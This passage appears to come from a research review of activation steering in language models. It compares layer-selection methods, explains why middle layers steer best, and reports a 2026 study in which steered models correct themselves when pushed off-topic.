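The learned ranking achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama 3 8B and 65% in Aya Expanse 8B with three layers per question. These figures exclude questions where the model was already almost certain of the right answer. The fixed set of layers that LayerNavigator chose lowered the average score on three of six traits in Aya, while the complete system did not lower the average for any trait in either model.

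Even so, the effective layers were in a narrow band in the middle of the network, not scattered through it. Their steering vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.6, so neighbouring layers were nearly interchangeable. When the exhaustive search had to choose three layers, it often included one of the first few, which had almost no effect. In those cases, the choice of layers in effect determined how strongly the model was steered.

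On 155 of the 206 questions where the model strongly favoured the wrong answer, no method changed its answer. Stronger steering also made the model's explanations severely incoherent in 942 cases. Of these, 915 came from one trait in Llama, mostly from steering five layers at once.

The per-input method averaged 81.3% across five models, compared with 78.9% for the original TopoSteer score, but TopoSteer took about half as long. The per-input method also needs labelled examples to train its components for each behaviour, and those components were not tested on other behaviours.

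### When later layers undo the push

Later layers can weaken a steering vector as well as amplify it. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered one layer along a probe's direction and measured the shift at the layers above. The shift disappeared within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers made the shift last to the output. This may partly explain why injecting joy at four layers worked so much better than injecting it at one.

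Models can also correct themselves in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered with a vector for body positions, it began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

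The model could make these corrections without detecting the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, and it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on matching prompts. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance, while text that followed an equally long on-topic opening scored 30.4. The wording of a correction may be a stronger reminder of the question, or other mechanisms may contribute.

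The choice of layer makes the comparison between models less certain. The features for Llama 3.3 70B came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80, but the researchers steered at layer 33 because it gave higher-quality results and more interpretable self-correction. In Gemma 2 27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more self-correction. They acknowledge that choosing layer 33 after seeing results could introduce bias, though they chose that layer before their main tests of which features cause the corrections.

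Llama 3.3 70B therefore had 47 layers left after the injection, while Llama 3.1 8B, which McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 19 of 32, had 13. They suspect that extra layers give a model more opportunity to correct the disturbance. If so, part of the difference between the models comes from the choice of layer. Size may still matter, because *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which they also cite, tested every layer of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that steering was less effective in larger models.

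### Generality or position?

The evidence so far doesn't show that general layers are easier to steer because they are general. In the closest test, on Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe score measured how well probes trained on sound or images worked on text, which is a form of generality. This score peaked at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, though across all layers it correlated moderately with the effect of steering (0.45). None of these studies compared the effect of steering a layer with that layer's usefulness for several unrelated tasks.

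A layer's position explains more than its generality about why steering works best in the middle layers. At an early layer, the model may not yet have computed the concept, so the averaged difference in activations can't represent it. At a late layer, little processing remains to turn a changed concept into different text. These two limits would make steering most effective in the middle even if every layer were equally general.

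But no fixed depth works for everything. The wedding vector worked best at a relative depth of 0.13, while one-word answers could be easiest to steer in the last few layers. A layer's depth seems to matter less than its position relative to where the model forms and uses the concept. If so, the best layer could also differ between MDLM and SEDD, even though they have the same architecture.

SEDD's best steering layers are later than MDLM's. To test whether generality explains this, researchers could fit probes for many unrelated tasks at every layer of both models. Generality could be the explanation if SEDD's most general layers are also later than MDLM's, but not if both models are most general at the same depth.
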